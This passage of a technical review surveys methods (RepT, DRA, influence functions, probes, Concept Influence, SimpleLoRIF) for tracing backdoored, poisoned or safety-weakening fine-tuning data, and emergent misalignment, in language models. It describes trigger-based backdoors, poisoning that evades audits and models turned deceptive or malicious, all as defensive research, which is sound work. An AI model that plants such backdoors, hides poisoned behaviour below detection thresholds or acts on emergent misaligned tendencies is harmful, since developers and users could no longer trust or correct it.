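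The 2025 version also changed the starting point from the model's own bad responses to a small set of examples that an outside classifier had identified as unsafe. In a test with unsafe conversations from ToxicChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, 51 of the 100 highest-ranked examples were unsafe, compared with 14 when the search started from the model's responses. A starting set of twenty examples was enough to beat the moderation classifiers WildGuard and Llama Guard, and a larger, more varied set worked even better.

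The 2026 method, denoised representation attribution (DRA), compares each training text with a few unsafe target texts, using either activations or gradients. It first reduces the contribution of neutral tokens in both. The paper reports that DRA outperforms the best existing methods, mostly moderation classifiers, at filtering jailbreak data and detecting gender bias. These classifiers take a lot of computation to train and recognise only the categories of harm they were trained on.

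Some evidence from retraining suggests that attribution can be the better filter. Jiao and colleagues found that removing the 30 examples LESS ranked highest made models safer than removing WildGuard's top 30. But this test did not include the added refusals that had misled the attribution methods in their other test. DRA also needs target texts that resemble the poison. A developer can easily collect toxic text, but would not know what to collect for a backdoor that recommends a particular company.

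Coalson, Bae and colleagues also score individual tokens rather than whole texts in *IF-GUIDE*. They developed this version of influence functions after finding the standard ones ineffective at identifying the training records behind toxic output.

### Gradients of activations instead of parameters

Methods that multiply gradients together can also favour short answers, whatever they contain. A training example's gradient is an average over its tokens, so short answers tend to have larger gradients.

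Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, avoid the parameters altogether. The same team had earlier found activation similarity much better than gradient methods at retrieving backdoored examples. Their new method, RepT, combines activations with gradients, but these gradients describe how the model's activations should change to make an answer more likely. RepT works as follows:

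1. Run a small set of prompts through the model and compare the activations of neighbouring layers. Choose the layer where the similarity is lowest, or the last layer if there is no clear minimum.
2. For each training example, record that layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. They summarise what the model has read just before it answers.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activations at the first token of the answer. This gives the direction in which the activations would have to move to start the answer that way.
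4. Join the two lists of numbers into one signature.
5. Make the same kind of signature for the bad answer, and rank the training examples by cosine similarity to it.

The team fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters each. For the backdoor test, they took 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers, and poisoned 5% of them. Each poisoned example had an instruction that began with the trigger "TY" and an answer with altered sentiment. The fine-tuned models showed the planted behaviour on at least 99% of prompts with the trigger.

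The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve as a range across the three models. In the last two tests, the training data contained false answers that replaced silver's chemical symbol (Ag) with sodium's (Na), or Canada with Korea.

| Test | Poisoned examples | RepT | LESS | Influence functions | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 250 of 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.05–0.11 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.05 |
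| Harmful answers | 250 of 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.09–0.22 | 0.05 |
| Silver as Na | 100 of 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.25–0.33 | 0.52–0.66 | 0.10 |
| Canada as Korea | 100 of 1,000 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.39–0.51 | 0.41–0.64 | 0.10 |

On the backdoor, all the parameter-gradient methods scored between 0.04 and 0.11, so most did little better than guessing. Each poisoned example was an ordinary Alpaca example with a short prefix and a changed answer, and it shared most of its words with clean examples. The harmful answers differed much more from the clean data, which probably explains why LESS did better on them. RepT got worse when it averaged over all the tokens instead of using only two, as expected if common words cause the problem.

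RepT can also trace a mistake to individual tokens within a training example. After fine-tuning on the false answers about silver, a model gave Na as the element with atomic number 47. RepT compared the tokens' activation gradients and identified "Na" in the training examples as the source of the mistake. A developer could then correct that word and keep the rest of the example.

The method is fast because it doesn't process the full set of parameter gradients. On Llama-2-7B with all its parameters fine-tuned, it took 26 minutes, while LESS took 140 hours. On Llama-2-70B fine-tuned with LoRA, it took about five hours, and on average 98.5 of its 100 highest-ranked examples were harmful.

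However, the backdoor test was favourable to RepT because the poisoned prompts and the failing prompt all began with the same two letters. Half of the signature describes the model's activations after reading the prompt, so it may mainly record that the trigger is there. A trigger spread over a whole paragraph, or one that depends on the subject of the conversation, might leave a weaker trace. The experiments also did not test whether removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining would remove the behaviour.

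### Reversing the meaning of test prompts

RepT needs a bad answer to trace. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2026) proposes a method intended to work without any knowledge of the attack. It uses EK-FAC to calculate each training example's average influence on a set of test prompts, then reverses the prompts' meaning and calculates the influence again.

Suppose a training example helps the model recognise "I loved this film" as positive. If the prompt becomes "I did not love this film", the same example should push the model toward the wrong answer, so its influence should change sign. But a poisoned example that teaches the model to call anything containing "James Bond" positive should keep a strong influence of the same sign, because the reversed prompt still contains the name. Δ-Influence, by contrast, looks for training examples whose influence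 falls when the input changes.

The first version of the method performed poorly. Li fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, on 50,000 examples, including 1,000 poisoned ones in which a person's name was replaced with "James Bond" and the label was positive. With "Sorry, NOT" added before each test prompt and exclamation marks after it, the method flagged 653 training examples, of which only 23 were poisoned. Li had also chosen the 100 test prompts with the most poison keywords, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

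An ensemble of six changes to the prompts did much better. The changes include negating a sentence, replacing words with their opposites, paraphrasing and reordering clauses. Li tested the ensemble on 1,000 examples from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, about 33 of them poisoned. One rule, which flags examples whose influence varies most across the changes, caught all the poisoned examples with about 17 false alarms. A stricter rule flags an example only if it looks suspicious under several kinds of change. It caught 91% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms.

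There are reasons to doubt these results. The first rule flags examples whose influence is unstable, whereas the original idea was that a poisoned example's influence stays the same. A paraphrase keeps the meaning and a negation reverses it, so a clean example's influence should also vary. Li argues that these changes interact with the trigger in different ways, but this is a new assumption. The figures for the stricter rule are also inconsistent. Three missed poisons and no false alarms among 1,000 examples would give an accuracy of 99.7%, but the paper reports 95%.

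Li also poisoned 1% of the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems, so that a small coding model answered "James Bond always wins" whenever the name appeared. This time the test prompts were the first 100 problems in the test set. Six of the ten highest-ranked training examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. Removing those 100 and retraining still eliminated the planted answer, with no loss of accuracy.

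About 60 poisoned examples must have remained in the data. Perhaps only a few poisoned examples mattered, as in the Witches' Brew attack on image classifiers, but here they all taught the same sentence. Removing 15 other poisoned examples would have tested this explanation, but Li reports no such comparison.

The ensemble needed too much memory to run on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. On that model, a simple influence threshold found all the poisoned examples, but only 5.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with 5% of the whole dataset. Even on T5-small, scoring 1,000 examples under the six changes took up to four hours on one A100 graphics card. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take more than two weeks.

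### Screening summaries by influence and meaning

Some poisoned examples contain no trigger. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026), the attacker supplies documents with distorted summaries so that the trained model also writes distorted summaries of ordinary documents. Some of the poisoned summaries reverse the document's sentiment or add toxic language, while others change one fact or describe men and women in stereotyped roles. The attacker keeps the text fluent, and the model's scores on standard tests barely change.

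Their screening method first fine-tunes a model on the whole dataset, including any poison. It then uses DataInf, a fast approximation of influence functions, to estimate how much each training example affects the loss on 1,000 clean documents and their summaries. The 20% of examples with the largest effects, positive or negative, go on to a second stage.

That stage compares the meaning of each summary with that of its document. Separate checks test for opposite sentiment, unsafe language, facts that the document does not support, and negative descriptions concentrated on one demographic group. The method flags any example that fails at least one check.

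Thota and Nilizadeh tested nine models on six datasets, using 2,000 to 30,000 training examples at a time. The most influential 20% of examples included 87% to 89% of the poisoned ones. Selecting only the top 10% would have caught 71% to 73%, while selecting the top 50% would have tripled the false positives. The whole procedure had a precision of 85% to 92%.

The checks on meaning must account for most of that precision. If 500 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, the top 2,000 by influence would contain about 440 of them, so only 22% of that first selection would be poisoned. This also helps explain why DataInf was useful here although it was among the weakest methods in RepT's tests. It only had to rank the poisoned examples in the top fifth, and the second stage then filtered out clean ones. A summary that subtly advertised a product could still pass all four checks.

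The last step is to unlearn the flagged examples without retraining from scratch. Ordinary training lowers the loss on its examples, whereas gradient ascent raises it. If B is a small batch of flagged examples, each step changes the parameters θ as follows:

new θ = θ + α · (sum of ∇L(z, θ) over the examples z in B)

The step size α is 0.00001 and each batch has 16 examples. The procedure takes at most 50 steps, because the loss can keep rising and too many steps would damage the model. Every ten steps, it tests the model on 500 clean documents using ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. If the score falls below 95% of its original value, the procedure restores the previous checkpoint. Unlearning about 1,000 examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card.

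Unlearning reversed 85.3% of the poisoned behaviour on average, by Thota and Nilizadeh's measure, and ROUGE-1 fell by less than 0.006. It took between a sixth and a quarter as much computation as full retraining. The poisoned models had also begun to copy sentences from the documents instead of rephrasing them, and unlearning undid 94% to 96% of that change. Recovery was still 78% to 82% against attackers who knew about the defence, including one who chose examples with only moderate influence.

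These recovery figures depend on the same kinds of checks that found the poison, so a distortion that the checks can't detect could escape both the initial search and the final test. ROUGE can't make up for this, because the poison hardly changed ROUGE scores. The reliance on clean validation data is another weakness. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that developers without such data use training examples with low influence, but calculating that influence already requires a target.

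They also propose a test for developers who receive a finished model without its training data. The test makes small changes to the first three sentences of a document, such as swapping letters or using synonyms, and measures how often the model then leaves those sentences out of its summary. The model's sensitivity is the relative increase in omissions, so a rise from 20% to 30% gives (30 − 20)/20 = 0.5. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive as clean ones. The test flags models whose sensitivity exceeds a threshold set using models known to be clean, and it identified every poisoned model without a false alarm. Because it relies on poisoned summarisers depending more on the start of a document, it would not transfer directly to a chatbot.

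### Auditing a model for a poisoned task

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for poison in finished models that perform many tasks. In the attack they study, the trigger is the task itself. For example, a model might mention a particular place whenever someone asks for a short poem, and behave normally otherwise. The auditor doesn't know which task is the trigger or what content was planted, but can query both the fine-tuned model and its base model.

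The audit first narrows down the tasks. It uses 4,229 prompts covering 141 tasks, and the base model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same text and give probabilities for the next token at each position. If p and q are their two sets of probabilities and m is the average of p and q, the difference between them is

JS = ½ · KL(p, m) + ½ · KL(q, m)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. JS is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. The audit averages JS over all positions and prompts for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

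Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a large difference doesn't prove that someone poisoned the task. The second stage samples answers from both models. It searches for phrases of one to six words that occur in at least three of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the base model's, and that contain a new word that is not in the prompt. If such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task, the audit reports poisoning.

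Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and half on Qwen2.5-7B. They added 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. For some models, every poisoned answer contained the same name or sentence, while for others the answers contained different members of a category, such as animals. The audit found the target tasks and planted content across a range of these settings, with few false positives on clean models. It detected strong attacks more reliably than weak ones. Access to the model's internal activations did not improve the audit's choice of tasks.

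The audit is designed to ignore effects below its 60% threshold. If a model mentions a certain company in 30% of its answers, the second stage will classify it as clean. Varied content could also be harder to detect, because no single phrase may recur often enough. The target task has to be among the candidates. The audit does not identify training examples, but a developer with the data could search it for the phrase the audit found.

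### Rare poison in large datasets

None of these methods requires the defender to know the trigger in advance, but they differ in what else they need.

| Method | Starting point | Other requirements | Poisoned share in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | A bad answer | Model weights, training data | 5–10% |
| DRA | A few unsafe texts | Model weights, training data | 66 or 97 unsafe examples (2025 version) |
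| Li | A set of test prompts | Model weights, training data | 1–20% |
| Thota and Nilizadeh | Four suspected kinds of distortion | Model weights, training data, clean documents | 2.5–50% |
| Localize-and-Detect | A list of candidate tasks | Queries to the fine-tuned and base models | 1–5% |

These shares may be higher than an attacker needs, since the success of Souly and colleagues' attacks depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. A few hundred poisoned examples would be well under 1% of a fine-tuning set with 100,000 clean ones.

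RepT's backdoor test used a realistic number of poisoned examples, also 250, but not much clean data. A detector that raises no false alarms on 4,750 clean examples could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 0.06%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fine-tuning set with 100,000 clean examples would produce about 60 false alarms alongside the 250 poisoned examples, which a person could easily check, but 100 million pretraining documents would produce about 60,000. Results from tests where 5% of the data is poisoned can therefore support some confidence about ordinary fine-tuning sets, provided the poison is equally recognisable there, but very little about pretraining.

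A method with a higher false alarm rate would lose precision much sooner as poisoned examples became rarer. In the earlier example with 500 poisoned summaries among 10,000, suppose the checks on meaning flag all 440 poisoned summaries that reach them and have a precision of 88%. They must then flag about 60 of the 1,560 clean summaries that reach them, or roughly 4%. If only ten of the 10,000 summaries were poisoned, the same procedure would catch about nine and raise nearly 80 false alarms, so its precision would be around 10%.

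Dilution affects Localize-and-Detect less directly, because the method measures what the model does. If ten poisoned examples among 100,000 still made a phrase appear in 60% of the answers to a task, the second stage would detect the phrase just as well. But fine-tuning on so much clean data would change the model's behaviour on many other tasks, and the poisoned task might no longer be among the three that the first stage selects.

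## Fine-tuning data that weakens safety without an attacker

Fine-tuning data can make a model less safe even if nobody has tampered with the data. After a developer fine-tunes a well-behaved chatbot on ordinary instructions and answers, the chatbot may help with requests it used to refuse. The data contains no trigger or planted phrase, and the examples responsible may be good answers to sensible questions, so a content filter is unlikely to catch them. Attribution is more likely to find them, because the developer can search for the training examples that most influenced the model's new harmful answers.

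### Harmless examples that undo refusals

In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson searched for the most damaging examples in two popular instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. After removing entries with malicious prompts or openly harmful content, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 of the remaining examples at a time and gave it 520 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the model gave a fully helpful answer to none of them.

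Their method needs about ten harmful requests, each paired with both a harmful answer and a refusal. If g(z) is the gradient for training example z, taken over the first ten tokens of its answer and scaled to a standard length, then

score of z = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g_harm is the average gradient of the harmful answers, and g_safe is the average gradient of the refusals. A high score means that training on z pushes the model towards harmful answers and away from refusals. He et al. also ranked examples by how similar their activations were to those of the harmful examples. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model fully complied with a harmful request.

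| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples chosen by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave a rate of 65.8%, so the worst harmless examples in Alpaca did about as much damage. The harmless examples also weakened other models. Llama-3-8B complied with 57% of the requests after training on the examples chosen by activations, compared with 26% after training on random ones.

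The score needed the comparison with refusals to work. When He and colleagues used only the harmful answers, the 100 lowest-scoring Dolly examples led to a rate of 47.9% and the highest-scoring ones to only 4.9%, the reverse of what the score should predict. Activations were less reliable than gradients. On GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems, the examples ranked most dangerous by activations did less harm than those ranked safest.

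Many of the selected examples were lists or arithmetic problems. Rewriting 100 random Alpaca answers as lists, with the same content, raised the compliance rate from 13% to 55.5%. This may be because safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. A refusal typically starts with "I'm sorry", and a model that has just learned to start with "1." may go straight to the instructions instead.

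In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a broader explanation. They compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on harmless data and found that it could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more willing to comply in general. Their filter therefore scores each example by how far it moves the model along a "compliance direction", the average difference between the model's activations for compliant answers and for refusals. The riskiest examples were open-ended questions with long answers, rather than the lists and sums that He and colleagues found, so a simple rule about format would be a poor filter. Toxicity filters such as Llama Guard also miss these examples, which contain nothing toxic.

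The damage doesn't grow steadily with the amount of training either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its parameters moved towards those of a model trained on harmful data. During the first, fast part of this movement, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Attribution scores that add up the effects of individual examples can't represent such a threshold. Removing the same thousand examples might restore safety in a model just past the threshold but do little for one far beyond it.

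### Emergent misalignment as an attribution problem

In emergent misalignment, the training data is bad only in a narrow way. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code have given malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not, and neither did models whose training prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The training examples and the harmful answers share almost no words or subject matter, so a search for similar text won't connect them.

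*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients can distinguish insecure code from secure code in fine-tuning data. It used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and compared each example's gradient with the gradients of harmful answers from a model fine-tuned on the insecure code. This comparison ranked insecure examples above secure ones with an AUC of 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only 0.604 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. With the original models, before the insecure fine-tuning, the AUCs were 0.431 and 0.552, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

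These results show some connection in the gradients, but they don't necessarily identify the cause of the misalignment. The fine-tuned models had already trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and that alone could make the two sets of gradients differ. Running the same test on a model fine-tuned on the secure code would help settle this. The result also depended on which model produced the harmful answers. With gradients from the Qwen model and Mistral's harmful answers as targets, the AUC fell to 0.247, so secure code usually ranked above insecure code.

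Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied which questions bring out the harmful behaviour. They measured the distance between the original model's activations for a question and its average activations for the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more "evil" when this distance was smaller, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between the two across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate.

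The form of the data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, such as a function that returns the wrong recommendation, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Across models and datasets, misalignment was about half as common with the code version as with the advice version. A filter that scores only how harmful the content is would probably score the two versions about the same.

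### Some bad advice does more damage

Examples within one bad dataset vary in how much they spread misalignment. In Paulo and colleagues' main experiment, all 5,900 training examples contained wrong career advice. Removing a fifth of them lowered the rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 45% to about 40% or raised it to almost 55%, depending on which fifth was removed.

Training on small parts of the data produced larger differences. Paulo and colleagues found that training on the most influential 10% raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points compared with a random 10%, while training on the least influential 10% lowered it by about 20 points. With only 5% of the data, the rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which examples were selected. The full dataset therefore contains far more bad advice than the model needs to become misaligned, which helps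 explain why removing a fifth of it achieved so little.

The most influential examples were often absurd. One advised a paralegal moving into technology to learn outdated programming languages or get a certificate in typewriting. A suggestion that an engineer with 14 years of experience take a beginners' course was among the least influential. But obvious wrongness only partly explained an example's influence. When a language model rated the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm and other qualities, its ratings correlated only moderately with the influence scores, and selecting data by the ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence scores did.

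Influence may partly reflect how well an example teaches the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential 20% of examples still gave bad advice on the training topic almost 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset. A model that learned the task less well would also do less harm on other topics.

How attribution compares with a content classifier depends on what else is in the data. When all the advice was bad, removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores made a significant difference to misalignment, but removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful did not. WildGuard correctly classified the whole dataset as unsafe, but its scores did not identify the examples that contributed most to misalignment.

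When half of the advice was good, WildGuard separated it from the bad advice almost perfectly, and much better than EK-FAC did. Removing EK-FAC's top 20% left the model slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's, even though WildGuard's top 20% contained more bad advice. A model trained only on the 20% that either method rated safest was not misaligned at all. WildGuard is probably the better choice for a developer with such a mixture, because the developer could use it to delete almost all the bad advice, not just the most influential part, and wouldn't have to train a misaligned model first.

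The influence scores also worked best on the model that produced them. Scores from two training runs of the same model with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Scores from other models still helped when Paulo and colleagues filtered the data for OLMo 3 7B, but they usually changed its misalignment less than its own scores did. Scores from models in the same family were not clearly better than scores from other families. A developer can therefore save computation by scoring data with a smaller model, but will probably lose some accuracy.

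### Using a concept as the target

A single harmful answer is hard to trace to the training data responsible because its gradient reflects its wording and subject as well as its harmfulness. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) gives the example of a model's answer that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Standard influence functions traced this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

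Their method attributes a trait instead of a particular answer. It represents the trait by a direction v in the activations of one layer. For "evil", researchers can find such a direction by comparing a model's activations when its instructions tell it to be evil with those when they tell it to be kind. If a(x) stands for the activations on a text x, then v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. The score of training example z is

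concept influence of z = −∇[v · a(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the usual influence function with the trait in place of the loss on the target. It has a minus sign because it estimates the effect of adding weight to z, so a positive score means training on z strengthens the trait.

Calculating this score takes as long as calculating ordinary influence. Kowal and colleagues therefore derive two much faster versions. If the inverse Hessian is replaced by the identity matrix, and the differences in how the parameters affect the activations on x and on z are ignored, what remains is −v · ∇ₐL(z). This is the extent to which the activations on z would have to move along v to make the training answer more likely. The difference between the activations for the training answer y and those for the model's own answer y′ gives a rough estimate of that movement:

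Projection Difference = v · [a(z, y) − a(z, y′)]

Generating the model's own answers takes time, so the fastest version leaves them out:

Vector Filter = v · a(z, y)

Vector Filter is the fastest of the three methods, but it can give a high score to an answer that the model would have produced anyway, even though training on that answer would change little. For 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference 142 seconds and the full method 1,170 seconds, not counting the calculation of the inverse Hessian.

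Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or mistakes in school maths. The team ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest, and had another model rate how evil Qwen's answers were, from 0 to 100. Concept Influence separated the damaging examples best on all four datasets. Fine-tuning on the full insecure-code dataset led to a score of about 1, while fine-tuning on only its most influential examples led to about 10.

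The fast methods did well on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resembled the harmful behaviour. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, probably because a wrong sum doesn't resemble harmful behaviour, even if training on many of them makes a model worse in other ways. Kowal and colleagues suggest using the fast methods when the training data and the behaviour concern similar things, and gradients when they are very different.

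The team also used a sparse autoencoder to explain the scores. This separate network breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active on any one text. People can often recognise what a feature represents. Adding up the influence of all the training examples that activate each feature shows which subjects contributed most. For the answer about revenge, Concept Influence pointed to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime instead of tax relief. Removing whole groups of examples chosen by Concept Influence also changed the evil score more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence functions. A developer can check a few dozen named groups much more easily than thousands of separate examples.

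On real data, the simplest method, Vector Filter, did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are close to zero on a scale of 100, so the safety improvement was small in absolute terms, but the filter cut the training data by 95%.

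A concept direction is useful only if it represents the behaviour the developer is worried about. Li and colleagues, in their study of distance to the training data, extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different bad datasets. In an OLMo model, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the activations of the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. A probe built from one misaligned model could therefore miss data that causes another kind of misalignment. Kowal and colleagues used a more general "evil" direction, which may reduce this problem but doesn't rule it out.

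A strong link between a document and a misalignment feature doesn't prove that the document causes misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced such features to human-written web documents and turned 1,000 of the highest-rated ones into instruction-answer pairs. After fine-tuning on these pairs, the two Gemma models tested never gave more than 4.6% misaligned answers.

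In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues tested their method on a deliberate backdoor. They poisoned a language model with 33 million parameters, compared its internal features with those of the clean model, and used the new features as attribution targets. The method found the poisoned examples with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, without using the trigger to choose the features. However, it needed the model from before the poisoning and clean data for comparison.

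### A flaw in real preference data

Most of these experiments used datasets that researchers had made bad on purpose. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a problem that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers also released its training data and intermediate checkpoints.

The problem appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a late stage of post-training. Each DPO example has a prompt and two answers, one accepted and one rejected, and training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request, but when the prompt also set a 50-word limit, it complied in 95 of 100 attempts. Other instructions about format or tone had a similar effect, and the problem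 was worse in the larger OLMo 2 32B.

The method describes both the new behaviour and each training example by a difference between activations, always measured in the model from before DPO:

behaviour vector = (activations for the new model's answer) − (activations for the old model's answer)

example vector = (activations for the accepted answer) − (activations for the rejected answer)

Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vector over 150 harmful prompts with formatting instructions to get a single probe. They ranked the 378,000 DPO examples by each example vector's cosine similarity to the probe. The example vector resembles Projection Difference, except that both answers it compares come from the dataset. To check the probe, they added it to the old model's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests, but only when the prompt included a formatting instruction, so the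 probe had captured this specific behaviour, not just harmfulness in general.

In the highest-ranked examples, the accepted answer complied with a request for explicit or insulting content and the rejected one refused. These labels were probably a side effect of how the dataset was made. GPT-4o graded answers from a pool of 20 models, and the highest-graded answer became the accepted one. If answers got higher grades for following detailed instructions, a harmful answer could score higher than a refusal.

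Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked examples, about 8% of the data, and repeating DPO reduced harmful answers by 63% on 120 test prompts from real conversations. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those examples instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly lowered maths scores. Both changes made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

Dropping every pair that contained an answer from any of four source models reduced harmful answers by 84%. But this result is hard to compare with the others because the filter may have removed much more data. If all 20 models appeared equally often, about 37% of the pairs would have included at least one of the four. The choice of models was also uncertain, because each ranking method selected a different four. The best set came from a version of the probe that compared each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors separately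 and kept the highest similarity.

Goodfire compared the probe with LESS, the gradient method, and with GPT-5-mini as a judge. The judge rated how toxic each answer was and ranked examples by the difference in toxicity between the accepted and rejected answers. The probe reduced harmful answers more than the other two methods when 30,000 examples were removed, but LESS and the judge both did better when only 3,000 were removed, the smallest number tested. A developer who wants to delete as little as possible may therefore do better with LESS or the judge, while the probe was better at finding harmful examples beyond the most obvious ones.

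Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. But the $30 doesn't include building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the team started with 8,000 and generated 100 answers to each, with and without the formatting instruction, from both versions of the model. GPT-5-mini had to rate all 3.2 million answers, whereas the judge rated only about 756,000 to rank the training data. The probe is therefore much cheaper for a developer who already has examples of the behaviour, but not necessarily for one who still has to find them.

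The team also tried to discover new behaviours without starting from a known failure. They compared the behaviour vectors of random test prompts with the example vectors of random training examples and grouped those with similar patterns. Two of the groups contained harmful requests that the model had started to accept, while others reflected changes in formatting or longer greetings. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim this method would have been enough to rediscover the problem with formatting instructions.

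### Filtering a million examples

Gradients are more practical for large datasets if the developer needs only a ranking. Reddy and colleagues' SimpleLoRIF uses LoRIF's compressed gradients but leaves out the curvature and calculates gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. Using a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, it processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 cards. At the hourly price Goodfire used, this would cost about $20.

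Reddy and colleagues ranked the examples by how similar their gradients were to those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, SafeRLHF. They removed the top 20%, called the rest SafeTulu, and fine-tuned four models on it with three random seeds each. The table shows how often GCG, a jailbreak that adds a specially optimised string of characters to a harmful request, worked. Each filter removed a fifth of the data. The judge, Qwen3 8B, rated each example's safety from 0 to 5.

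| Model | All data | Random removal | LLM judge | He and colleagues | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The "up to 22%" improvement in the paper's summary is the relative fall for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. The relative fall for Llama 3.1 8B was larger, at 40%, but random removal accounted for almost half of it. SafeTulu also gave the lowest attack success rates for ActorBreaker, a jailbreak that approaches a harmful subject gradually over several messages, but these were only 3 to 7 points lower than with training on all the data. Scores on general, maths, coding and medical tests mostly changed little. The filter reduced the damage, but the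 fine-tuned models remained easy to jailbreak.

These results are also more encouraging about transfer between models than Paulo and colleagues' were, since gradients from one small Qwen model improved the data for Llama and OLMo. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general loss of safety transfers more easily than the indirect link between insecure code and harmful advice.

The comparison with the judge depends strongly on how much data each method removes. For Llama 3.2 1B, the team tried several amounts:

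| Share removed | LLM judge | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

When up to 10% of the data was removed, the two methods' results differed by less than the uncertainty. Beyond 10%, filtering with the judge made the model easier to jailbreak than not filtering. Reddy and colleagues conclude that no truly harmful examples were left for the judge to remove.

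Tied scores probably explain much of this. The judge could give only six scores, and the procedure chose at random among examples tied at the cutoff. At the 20% removal level, it removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of several quite different collections of maths, code and tables. Such uniform rates suggest that nearly all the examples in these collections had the same score. If so, only about 5% of Tulu 3 had a worse score, and roughly three quarters of the removed examples were chosen at random. The main comparison therefore shows that gradients can rank examples that a judge scores as equally harmless. It is weaker evidence of how the methods compare on examples that a judge can recognise as unsafe, and a judge with a finer scale might have done better.

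Surprisingly, the gradient ranking removed 39% of WildJailbreak, a collection that includes refusals of harmful requests. One of the removed examples was a short refusal. In Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, gradient methods had also confused refusals with unsafe examples. Losing too many refusals might be one reason why removing 40% of the data brought no benefit.

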